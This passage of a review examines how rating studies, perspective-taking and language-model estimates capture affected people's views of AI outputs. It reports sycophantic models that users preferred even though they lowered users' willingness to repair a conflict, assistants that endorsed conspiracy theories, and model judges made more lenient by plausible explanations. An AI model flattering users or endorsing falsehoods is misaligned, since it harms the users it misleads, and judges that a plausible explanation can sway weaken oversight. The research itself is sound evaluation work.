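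The DICES raters judged conversations that other people had held. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers to their own questions. Each participant first described their background and values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

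The models' ranking changed with the participants and the subject. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of this variation may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants in the US sample would have picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when choosing between it and three others.

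PRISM also found that what participants said they generally wanted from a model correlated only weakly with how they later rated it on the same qualities. Researchers still use the data to study individual preferences, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests models fine-tuned to particular users.

### Disabled people's ratings of ableist comments

Online platforms use AI to find abusive comments, and the people those comments target have an obvious interest in whether it works. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments about or to disabled people and 25 other comments. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity and ableism on ten-point scales. Four language models rated the same comments, and three toxicity classifiers, which are programs built to detect abuse,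 scored them for toxicity only. These are the average scores:

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | – | – |

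Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did on both scales. The classifiers scored them three to four points lower than disabled people did. They did especially badly on comments without hostile words, as did the language models to a lesser degree. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

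A model's average toxicity score can match disabled people's average even when it ranks the comments differently. Gemini's scores were the lowest of the four language models, but its ranking of the ableist comments was closest to that of disabled people (a rank correlation of 0.51). GPT-4's average was closer to theirs, but its ranking was less similar (0.36). A platform could partly compensate for Gemini's low scores by lowering the threshold for removing a comment, but changing the threshold would not fix a poor ranking.

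Claude's high scores could also cause harm. A comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur got 6.6 for ableism from Claude but 1.33 from disabled raters. A platform that relied on Claude's score might remove a disabled person's objection to abuse.

The raters' reasons contained information that their scores did not. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have light-sensitive migraines. Claude called this a misunderstanding of disability, in terms general enough to fit almost any comment, while a disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight. In a separate part of the study, 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. They liked that some were brief, but found many generic, presumptuous or judgemental. Llama's scores were close to disabled participants' scores, but it often began by calling a comment "not ableist, but potentially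 condescending", a description that several participants rejected.

Phutane and colleagues gave participants definitions of toxicity and ableism but did not give them to the models, so some of the difference between people's and models' ratings may come from the wording of the task. The scores for individual comments are also based on few people, because each person rated at most ten comments. On average, a comment could have received only six or seven ratings from the 130 disabled raters and three from the 60 non-disabled raters.

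### Variation within groups

A one-point gap between two groups' average ratings can matter to a platform that removes comments above a fixed score, but it doesn't let anyone predict an individual's rating with much confidence. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by one point on average, and individual ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of two points within each group. Group membership would account for about 6% of the variation in ratings. A randomly chosen member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 64% of the time.

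Phutane and colleagues found considerable variation among disabled raters, and they treat ableism as partly subjective. PRISM participants also disagreed widely. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to share their values averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 26. People from different backgrounds often asked the same questions, such as whether God exists, but rated the answers differently.

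Some of this variation is error rather than opinion. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from carelessness or badly designed questions. One of their reasons for dropping a rater was that the person gave every conversation the same label. This probably removed inattentive people, but it might also have removed someone who really found all the replies acceptable. Asking people to rate some items twice would help, because people who often contradict themselves are not reliably reporting their own views.

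### Supporters of opposing parties and positions

Groups defined by their opinions can differ much more than demographic groups, at least when an answer takes a side. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

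That Democrats noticed it too is better evidence than the Republican ratings alone, since a Democrat has less motive to complain of a slant towards her own side. In a later round of the research, which Hall describes in his newsletter post *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. Supporters of both parties, and independents, gave higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes language models, on matters unrelated to this research.)

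Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. They chose 20 contested policy questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and took 200 prompts from Reddit posts. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. Each of the 7,434 US participants read four answers and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". They used a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree").

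| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one with "maximum equal approval". Each answer has two approval scores, s₁ and s₂, one from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The researchers choose the frontier answer with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier condition, an answer that everybody disliked equally would count as neutral. Going by the averages in the table, the condition rules out Grok's usual answer, even though its gap is only 0.01, because both sides prefer the balanced answer.

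The balanced answer met the definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and its approval was only about 0.06 below that of an answer arguing the reader's own side. The gap was much larger on some issues. For example, opponents of legal abortion approved of the balanced answer 26 percentage points less than of an answer on their side. Approval was also modest, since a score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75).

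In the study by Stray and colleagues, people agreed that an answer was fair almost as readily when it gave both sides as when it argued only for their own, with an average difference of no more than 2 points. A high fairness rating from one side therefore doesn't show that the answer included the other side's view. Ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion also correlated strongly, and the researchers conclude that they all measure roughly the same thing, approval that depends partly on ideology. Adding questions to such a survey may therefore give little new information. It is much more informative to add people who disagree with one another, because a one-sided answer is easy to recognise once both sides have rated it.

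### Approval now and regret later

The raters described so far judged each answer as soon as they read it. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may like the answer but later regret following it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. In its live experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic model raised their ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51. It also raised their belief that they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51 (95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.78). These estimates are adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

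Participants therefore preferred the model that made them less willing to make up with the other person. Whether that harmed them depends on the conflict, because some of them may have been in the right. But the model's agreement was not evidence that they were, and their quality ratings did not show that the model had changed their minds.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The researchers used a language model to check for three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would let the assistant make value judgements for her, and that she would let it take decisions that depended on her values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted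 beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. This is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, who may be unusual. The automated classification also makes mistakes, and it mostly identifies potential harm. The researchers add that some users may simply want to defer to an assistant, so their approval would be sincere and possibly lasting.

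In a small number of conversations, users described what had happened next. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and had ended relationships or moved house as a result. Most of this second group still believed the theories. Asking for a rating later makes it more accurate only if the person has learned by then what went wrong. The first group's later ratings would have reflected their regret, but the second group's might have been as favourable as before.

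### Feedback given in hindsight

*RLHS* (2025) describes a way to supply that knowledge without waiting. The method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", changes when somebody rates the advice. Suppose the loan applicant pays 900 a month on her debts, has 24 months left, and asks a chatbot how to lower her payments.

1. The chatbot recommends a new loan that would replace her debts and cost 600 a month for 48 months. She decides to take it. If she rated the advice now, she might give it 9 out of 10, because she has 300 more to spend each month.
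2. A simulation works out what would follow from her decision. She would pay 28,800 in total instead of 21,600, and would still be in debt two years after she could have been free of it.
3. She, or someone evaluating the advice in her place, sees this outcome and only then gives a rating. It might now be 4 out of 10.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on the later rating, so that it learns to give advice that people still like once they know the consequences.

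In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this training produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. Both methods train a model on ratings but differ in what the evaluator knows, so the comparison suggests that the immediate ratings caused the less useful advice.

The method relies on the simulation including the consequences that matter. If the applicant needed the extra 300 a month to avoid eviction, a simulation that counted only the total cost would make good advice look bad. Long chains of events are even harder to include, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to the simulator may not capture them. Sensible advice also sometimes turns out badly by chance, and a person who sees one unlucky future may blame the advice. Showing evaluators a range of possible outcomes would reduce this problem but make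 their task harder.

### People who never give a rating

A thumbs-up button collects the user's opinion but not the opinions of other people affected by the answer, such as the sister who received a message the assistant wrote or the other party to the conflict in the sycophancy experiment. They may not know that a chatbot was involved. To ask them, a developer would have to find them and reveal a private conversation, so in practice the ratings reflect their interests only if the user considers them. Kirk and colleagues note that a person's preferences can conflict with their own interests and with other people's.

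Researchers can recruit members of an affected group, but the label they recruit by may not match the experience that matters. Aroyo and colleagues say they use demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure. In the ableism study, a deaf participant might rate a comment about autism. To spare participants distress, the questions asked about "a person with a disability" who reads the comment. The ratings therefore measure how disabled people think such a comment would affect someone, which may differ from how it affects them. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their opinions on issues such as deportation, so a person at risk of deportation counted the same as anyone else who opposed it.

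Leaving a group out of a sample can make its members worse off even when the average improves. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. Compared with the choice of a representative sample, the choice of an all-white sample tended to suit the population as a whole slightly better, but people who were not white less well.

### Accuracy, benefit and the origin of an output

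Ratings are good evidence of how affected people react to an output, if the raters resemble those people and the claim is about their reactions at the time of rating. If most disabled raters find an explanation condescending, a developer has little reason to insist that it is respectful.

Somebody has to check the facts to establish whether an answer is accurate. Hall points out that people may perceive a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. In 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing questions about values, so their balanced format doesn't show how to answer a question of fact. Raters can still contribute facts for others to verify when researchers ask for reasons, as the participant who knew about partial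 blindness did.

Showing that advice benefits people requires tracking what happens to them, including those who haven't noticed any harm. For the loan advice, a lender's repayment records would be more informative than a satisfaction score.

Ratings also provide almost no information about how a system produced its output. The two loan models in the earlier example would get the same ratings for their identical letters, although only one used religion as a factor. The political ratings have the same limit. Hall's respondents found Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in 2025, while Stray and colleagues found almost equal approval for a later version from both sides. The model may have changed, or the results may differ because the studies used different questions and measures. Even if a change in the ratings were confirmed, it would not show whether the cause was the training data,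 the feedback or the company's instructions to the model.

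## Estimating the view of affected people without asking them

A developer who can't recruit enough affected people can instead use perspective-taking, where other people or a language model estimate what the affected people would think.

### Imagining a person's view and asking for it

Most people expect to understand someone better if they imagine that person's perspective. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments testing whether this is true. They first described several of the tests to 336 online workers, and about 68% predicted that people told to adopt the other person's perspective would be more accurate than people who weren't.

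The tests included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. The instruction did not consistently make people more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less accurate. It made them rely less on their own point of view, but whatever they used instead was no more accurate.

Relying less on one's own view helps only when the other person sees things differently. If a husband and wife both favour strict lending rules, he will predict her opinion correctly by assuming she agrees with him, and imagining how her view might differ can only mislead him. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that both spouses had the same ones.

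The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

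| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 1.21 and 1.15 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

Imagining the partner's day made the average error significantly larger (p = 0.031), although the drop in exactly correct answers could be due to chance. Asking the partner helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The experimenters had chosen unrelated statements, so an answer to one revealed little about the others.

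Predictors also judged their own accuracy poorly. On average, they thought they had got about 14 statements right but had got about six. Those who had asked were no more confident than those who had guessed. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read one another's minds, likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when their method works. A bank officer who imagines how an applicant will take being refused may therefore feel sure and be wrong, even if he knows her well.

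### Estimating the average view of a group

Estimating a group's view is different because the estimator doesn't have to know what any one member thinks. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) used 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men. They asked 274 women and 272 men each to judge a random selection, and collected about 54 judgements from each gender for every comment. A comment's female toxicity rate is the share of women who called it "toxic" or "very toxic", and its male rate is the same share among men. Another 258 men and women then estimated these rates as percentages.

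If every answer costs the same, asking members of the group for their own judgement is often better than asking anyone to estimate the group's view. Duan and colleagues found that estimates varied less than individual judgements but were more biased, and collecting more estimates does not remove a shared bias. Estimates were better when members of the group were expensive to reach and the budget was small. They also improved when people estimated the male and female rates side by side.

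On a small budget, combining the two methods worked best. The researchers averaged many cheap estimates from outsiders and corrected them with a few judgements from members. Suppose outsiders put the average toxicity rate of a set of comments at 45%, while a small sample of members puts it at 60%. A developer could then raise the outsiders' estimates for similar comments by 15 points. Because this correction comes entirely from members, the developer still has to ask some affected people, but fewer of them.

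Some researchers try to make the estimators more empathetic. In *Labeling in Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) did this with people labelling sexist material. The extended abstract reports that their labels agreed with an expert consensus 10 to 20% more than labels from standard methods did. The experts may have understood sexism well, but agreement with them doesn't measure agreement with the women the material targets.

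### Squared bias, correlated errors and variance

Some of the same researchers then gave the task to language models. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that people and models can be compared fairly once it is clear what both are estimating. The target is the group's average judgement,

f*(x, g) = E[Yₕ(x)],

where x is a comment, g is the group, and Yₕ(x) is 1 if a randomly chosen member h finds the comment toxic and 0 if not. Nobody observes this average directly. An outsider can guess it, and a sample of members gives an approximation.

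If one averages k estimates of the same kind, the expected squared error is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Here μ is the bias, or how far off the estimates are on average. V is the variance of a single estimate around that average, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. The middle term is a correlation floor. If the estimators share a culture and read the same websites, they make some of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

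Suppose 60% of a group would object to a comment, and one randomly chosen member is asked whether she would. Her yes or no is an unbiased estimate of the 60%, because 60% of the people who might have been picked would say yes. But it is very noisy, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of five independently chosen members cuts the mean squared error to 0.24 / 5 = 0.048. A model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05, about the same as the average of five members.

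The table adds outsiders who estimate the percentage, with an invented bias of −0.25, a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.2. It assumes that the model's random errors are independent from one run to the next.

| Number averaged | Members' own answers | Outsiders' estimates | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
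| 50 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.040 |

A single model estimate is much more accurate than asking one member of the group, but asking ten members is more accurate than any number of model estimates. Running the model again barely helps because nearly all its error is bias.

An error of 0.05 is also large in absolute terms. Its square root is about 0.22, so the model's estimate is typically off by about 22 percentage points, as is an estimate from five members. The number of members a model can match also depends on how much the group disagrees. If 90% of the group objected, one member's answer would have a variance of only 0.09, and a model with an error of 0.05 would be less accurate than asking two members.

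### One model against several members

Amin and colleagues used the 120 comments and the judgements of women and men that Duan and colleagues had collected, and recruited 97 non-binary people as a third group. Each model received definitions of toxicity and a comment, and estimated what percentage of a given group would find the comment toxic, without seeing anyone's ratings. People had answered the same question, so the researchers could compare the models' estimates directly with theirs.

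In the main comparison, all three GPT models had lower error than a single human estimator for all three groups. The models' estimates were less biased and varied much less. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, while some of the models overestimated it. For comments judged by women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

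Rating tasks commonly use three to five people per item, and a developer who would otherwise ask three women about each comment could do about as well with one of these models. The finding is not a reason to drop a panel of 50, and the researchers needed the panel to learn how accurate the models were.

Amin and colleagues suggest that people do worse than models partly because two kinds of error reinforce each other. Suppose a man estimates what share of women would object to a comment about harassment. He may know few women who have experienced it, which lowers his estimate by 0.1, and he may apply his own higher threshold for offence, which lowers it by another 0.1. Together, these errors produce a squared error of (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04, twice the 0.02 they would contribute if they occurred separately. A model's errors may have less closely connected sources, such as gaps in its training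 text and the later training that makes it cautious.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Human estimators were less accurate about the other gender, as the account predicts, but the effect was much stronger when women judged for men than when men judged for women. The researchers could not measure the two kinds of error separately. They did compare models before and after the later training, which made one Gemma model's estimates about 33 times less variable but increased its average bias from about 1 percentage point to about 10. A developer's safety training may therefore affect its model's estimates of what other people think.

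Accuracy depended on both the model and the prompt. Some models did worse than people, and a medium-sized model from one company could beat a larger one from another. Adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally reduced the error of OpenAI's open-weight models, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Combining models from different companies brought modest gains, but the combination was often still less accurate than the best single model. A developer needs some answers from a given group to know which model and prompt to trust for that group.

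### Narrow groups and differences between groups

The models did worse with more specific or less common groups. Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on the safety ratings in the DICES dataset, and all of them became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated women who were Black or Latina. Errors were generally larger for Black raters than for white raters.

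Part of this increase may have come from the measurement. A narrow group contains only a few of the DICES raters, so its recorded average is uncertain, and even a perfect estimate of the group's view would appear to have some error. But narrowing the group did not always increase the error. When the target narrowed from people in Generation Z to men in Generation Z, and then to those men with no education beyond high school, several models became more accurate. The researchers suggest that these men may be well represented in training text, so the size of a group is only a rough guide to how accurately a model will estimate its view.

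A model that gave every group the same estimate for a comment could also get a low error, because nearly everyone dislikes some comments and almost no one minds others. To measure how well a model distinguished between groups, Amin and colleagues took the difference between two groups' toxicity rates for each comment. They then calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the estimated and real differences.

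For women and men, people estimating for their own gender reached a correlation of 0.27 and the best model reached 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. People estimating for the other gender did slightly better than both, at 0.35. For men and non-binary people, people reached 0.31, while several models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-5.1, scored between 0.05 and 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 at low to moderate reasoning effort came close to the human score. Women and non-binary people agreed so closely about the comments that there was almost no difference to estimate.

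Even the best of these correlations, 0.35, is weak. It accounts for about 12% of the variation in the differences between groups, so neither people nor models were good at predicting which comments would divide men from women. The figures for non-binary people are also less certain, because each comment had only about 15 judgements from that group. If 60% of non-binary people object to a comment, an estimate from a sample of 15 will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a sample of 54.

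### Reasoning can make the estimate worse

Amin and colleagues found that reasoning first sometimes made a model's estimates of a group's view considerably worse. In one case, a comment called men trash, and a Qwen3 model estimated how many non-binary people would find it toxic. The model reasoned that few would, because the comment attacked men and non-binary people were not its target, and it estimated 42%. The real figure was 89%, probably because people reacted to the comment's hostility without working out whom it covered.

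The researchers call this criterion drift. The model's reasoning shifts from what people would say about a comment to whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. In the traces they inspected, this lowered the estimates. A smaller Qwen3 model's estimates had averaged 79% before reasoning, above the true average of 63%, so reasoning made them more accurate. The larger model's estimates had averaged 61%, already slightly too low, and reasoning moved them further from the true average.

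The finding also applies to developers who instruct a model to consider how affected people would see its answer. The model has to estimate their view while it writes, and it may substitute its own standard in the same way. A user who reads that the model has "considered the applicant's perspective" can't tell whether it estimated the applicant's view or applied its own standard. A developer could test the instruction by showing affected people answers written with and without it.

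### Models that speak as members of a group

Besides using a model to estimate a percentage, a developer can tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, which researchers call persona prompting, and treat the replies like interviews with affected people.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models, including GPT-4. For each of 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, they collected answers from people who had the identity, people who did not but imitated it, and models instructed to adopt it. They then measured whether the models' answers were more like those of the people who had the identity or those of the people imitating it.

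Models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. People with impaired vision form opinions on immigration for the same reasons as everyone else, and few would start by mentioning their eyesight. When models answered questions about life as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six measures of similarity. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people.

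Wang and colleagues attribute this to the text models learn from. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model rarely learns that a particular passage came from a blind author, and text that mentions blind people may well be by somebody else. A prompt that names the identity therefore leads the model to draw on what others write about the group. To reduce this problem, the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers given as Black men and Black women often moved closer to those of real members of these groups, but a gap remained.

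They also found that models flatten groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the most likely answer for a group leaves out its minorities. If 60% of a group would object to an output, and a model gives the most likely answer each time it plays a member, all 100 of 100 simulated members will object. Higher randomness settings produce more variety, but in these tests they did not restore all the missing variety.

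These were models from 2023, and newer ones may do better, especially if their training has changed. The results are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues also asked for toxicity judgements and found no misportrayal in them. A stereotype has much more room to appear in a free answer about someone's life than in a judgement of a comment. A model's success at estimating toxicity rates for a group is therefore poor evidence that it can stand in for that group in an interview.

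Amin and colleagues summarise other studies of personas that had mixed or negative results. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that demographic prompts did not reliably improve predictions of individual judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to imitate individual raters and found that demographic features were not enough to predict those raters' views. Both results are consistent with rating studies, which find wide disagreement within groups. Meister and colleagues report that models describe the spread of opinion in a group more accurately than they reproduce it by role-playing its members, so a developer who wants to know the spread should ask the model for it directly.

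Playing one specific person is even harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the poster and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and classified each reply by whether it had changed the poster's view.

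The models were wrong in 41 to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Some models counted too many replies as persuasive, and others too few. Real posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so if a developer consults several models and they agree, they may all be making the same error.

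This test is demanding because the models had only a post to work from, and a stranger reading the same post might also struggle to predict what would change its writer's mind. The test still applies to a company that wants to predict how an applicant it refused will respond to an explanation, since the company usually knows roughly as little about her views.

A model's answers reflect a perspective even when its instructions don't specify one. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) asked 104 people and four models whether each of 101 everyday situations was sexist, and why. Explanations from people and models took the same three perspectives, those of the victim, the perpetrator and the person judging, but in different proportions. Llama 3.1's explanations took the victim's perspective more often than the GPT models' did, and GPT-4's leaned towards impartiality.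 GPT-3's sometimes drew on experiences it could not have had and described it as a woman. These models are old now, but anyone using a newer one to raise the concerns of affected people would still need to check whose concerns it tends to leave out.

### Averages, disagreement and the right to object

Suppose 100 people have been refused loans, and a bank wants to know whether they think it should count debts taken on to care for a relative. Forty of them have cared for a relative, and 36 of those object to counting the debts. Of the other 60, 24 object, so 60 of the 100 object in total.

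A model that estimates 60% for both carers and everyone else gets the overall average right but misses the most useful fact in the data, which is that 90% of carers object and only 40% of the others do. A developer could not learn from the average whom the rule burdens. Amin and colleagues present the average as a first step and treat the distribution of views as a separate target, which their main results do not cover.

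Even an accurate distribution of carers' opinions would not replace an objection from the person affected. The applicant who cared for her mother can say that the rule is unacceptable to her, give her reasons, answer the bank's reply and perhaps accept a compromise. She can also tell the bank that she has already paid off the car loan in her file, which no estimate of carers' opinions would reveal. She has a claim to be heard because the refusal affects her, and predicting her view more accurately does not give anyone else that claim. Amin and colleagues agree that some decisions need the direct participation of those affected, even where a model would give the better estimate.

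Wang and colleagues also urge caution because other people have stood in for disabled people before. Researchers have studied blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people, and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. These stand-ins usually meant well, but their views displaced those of disabled people because institutions could listen to them instead. A cheap, fluent model could have the same effect on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues are less critical of using models to supplement people, for instance to test a questionnaire or to spare participants distressing material.

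### Model judges and plausible explanations

Developers also use language models as judges that score the outputs of other models. A bank could have such a judge read its refusal letters in place of applicants and flag the decisions that look wrong. The judge would receive a decision and a reason for it, as an applicant does.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect models that judge answers about images. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong. Each model judged every answer both without an explanation and with different explanations, so any change in its verdict came from the explanation or from chance.

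| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered it no further, so an explanation can mislead a judge even if its writer does not intend it to. Judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when they were shown no explanation.

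They also rejected fewer correct answers, which is a benefit. To find out whether the explanations had improved or worsened their judgement, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which relies on two quantities,

d′ = z(W) − z(C) and c = ½[z(W) + z(C)],

where W and C are the shares of wrong and correct answers that a judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. Applied to the averages in the table, d′ is about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain one, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Averaging over the individual judges, the researchers found no clear change in d′ and a significant fall in c.

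The judges therefore became more lenient but no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Unlike the Dublin court experiment, this one varied whether the decision was right, but it used models as judges and questions that have correct answers.

Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which nearly offset the additional wrong ones they accepted. An institution that checked only overall accuracy might conclude that explanations were harmless, but the figure that matters to people who have received a wrong decision is the rejection rate for wrong answers.

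Empty explanations, which were generic text that didn't support the answer, made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. The judges were evidently responding to what an explanation claimed and not just to its presence, unlike the people in the photocopier queue who accepted an empty reason for a small favour. This makes the problem harder to solve by filtering out meaningless text, because the misleading explanations were relevant and coherent.

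Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. The eight open-source models had the largest declines, about 20 points on average. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem before reading the proposed answer, helped only to a limited extent, and the amount varied by model.

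A bank using such a judge could reduce the risk by having it assess each refusal twice, with and without the letter, and sending the case to a person when the verdicts differed. Both verdicts would still be based only on what was in the file. If the file listed the repaid car loan, the judge would probably find the refusal reasonable either way.

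## Evaluations that affected people help to design and carry out

In a participatory evaluation, affected people choose some of the questions, criteria or test cases, or carry out the tests. By contrast, a model that judges refusal letters applies criteria that the bank or the model's developer chose.

Affected people's influence over an evaluation varies. A bank might show refused applicants some past decisions and ask which look unfair, or let them choose among measures of fairness that its data scientists already use. Applicants have more influence if they write their own criteria, and more still if they can search the model for failures that nobody at the bank had considered. They have the most if they decide whether the bank uses the model at all. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, point out that most research has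 given people little influence, asking them to judge predictions, pick between models or choose from standard measures.

### Students who checked the labels on their own talk

People who start by judging cases they are given may end up disputing the criteria. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, studied a system that uses a language model, GPT-5.1, to label what students say to each other in mathematics lessons. It gives sentences labels such as off-task talk, claim or disagreement. The students don't use the system, but its labels could affect how teachers and researchers see them.

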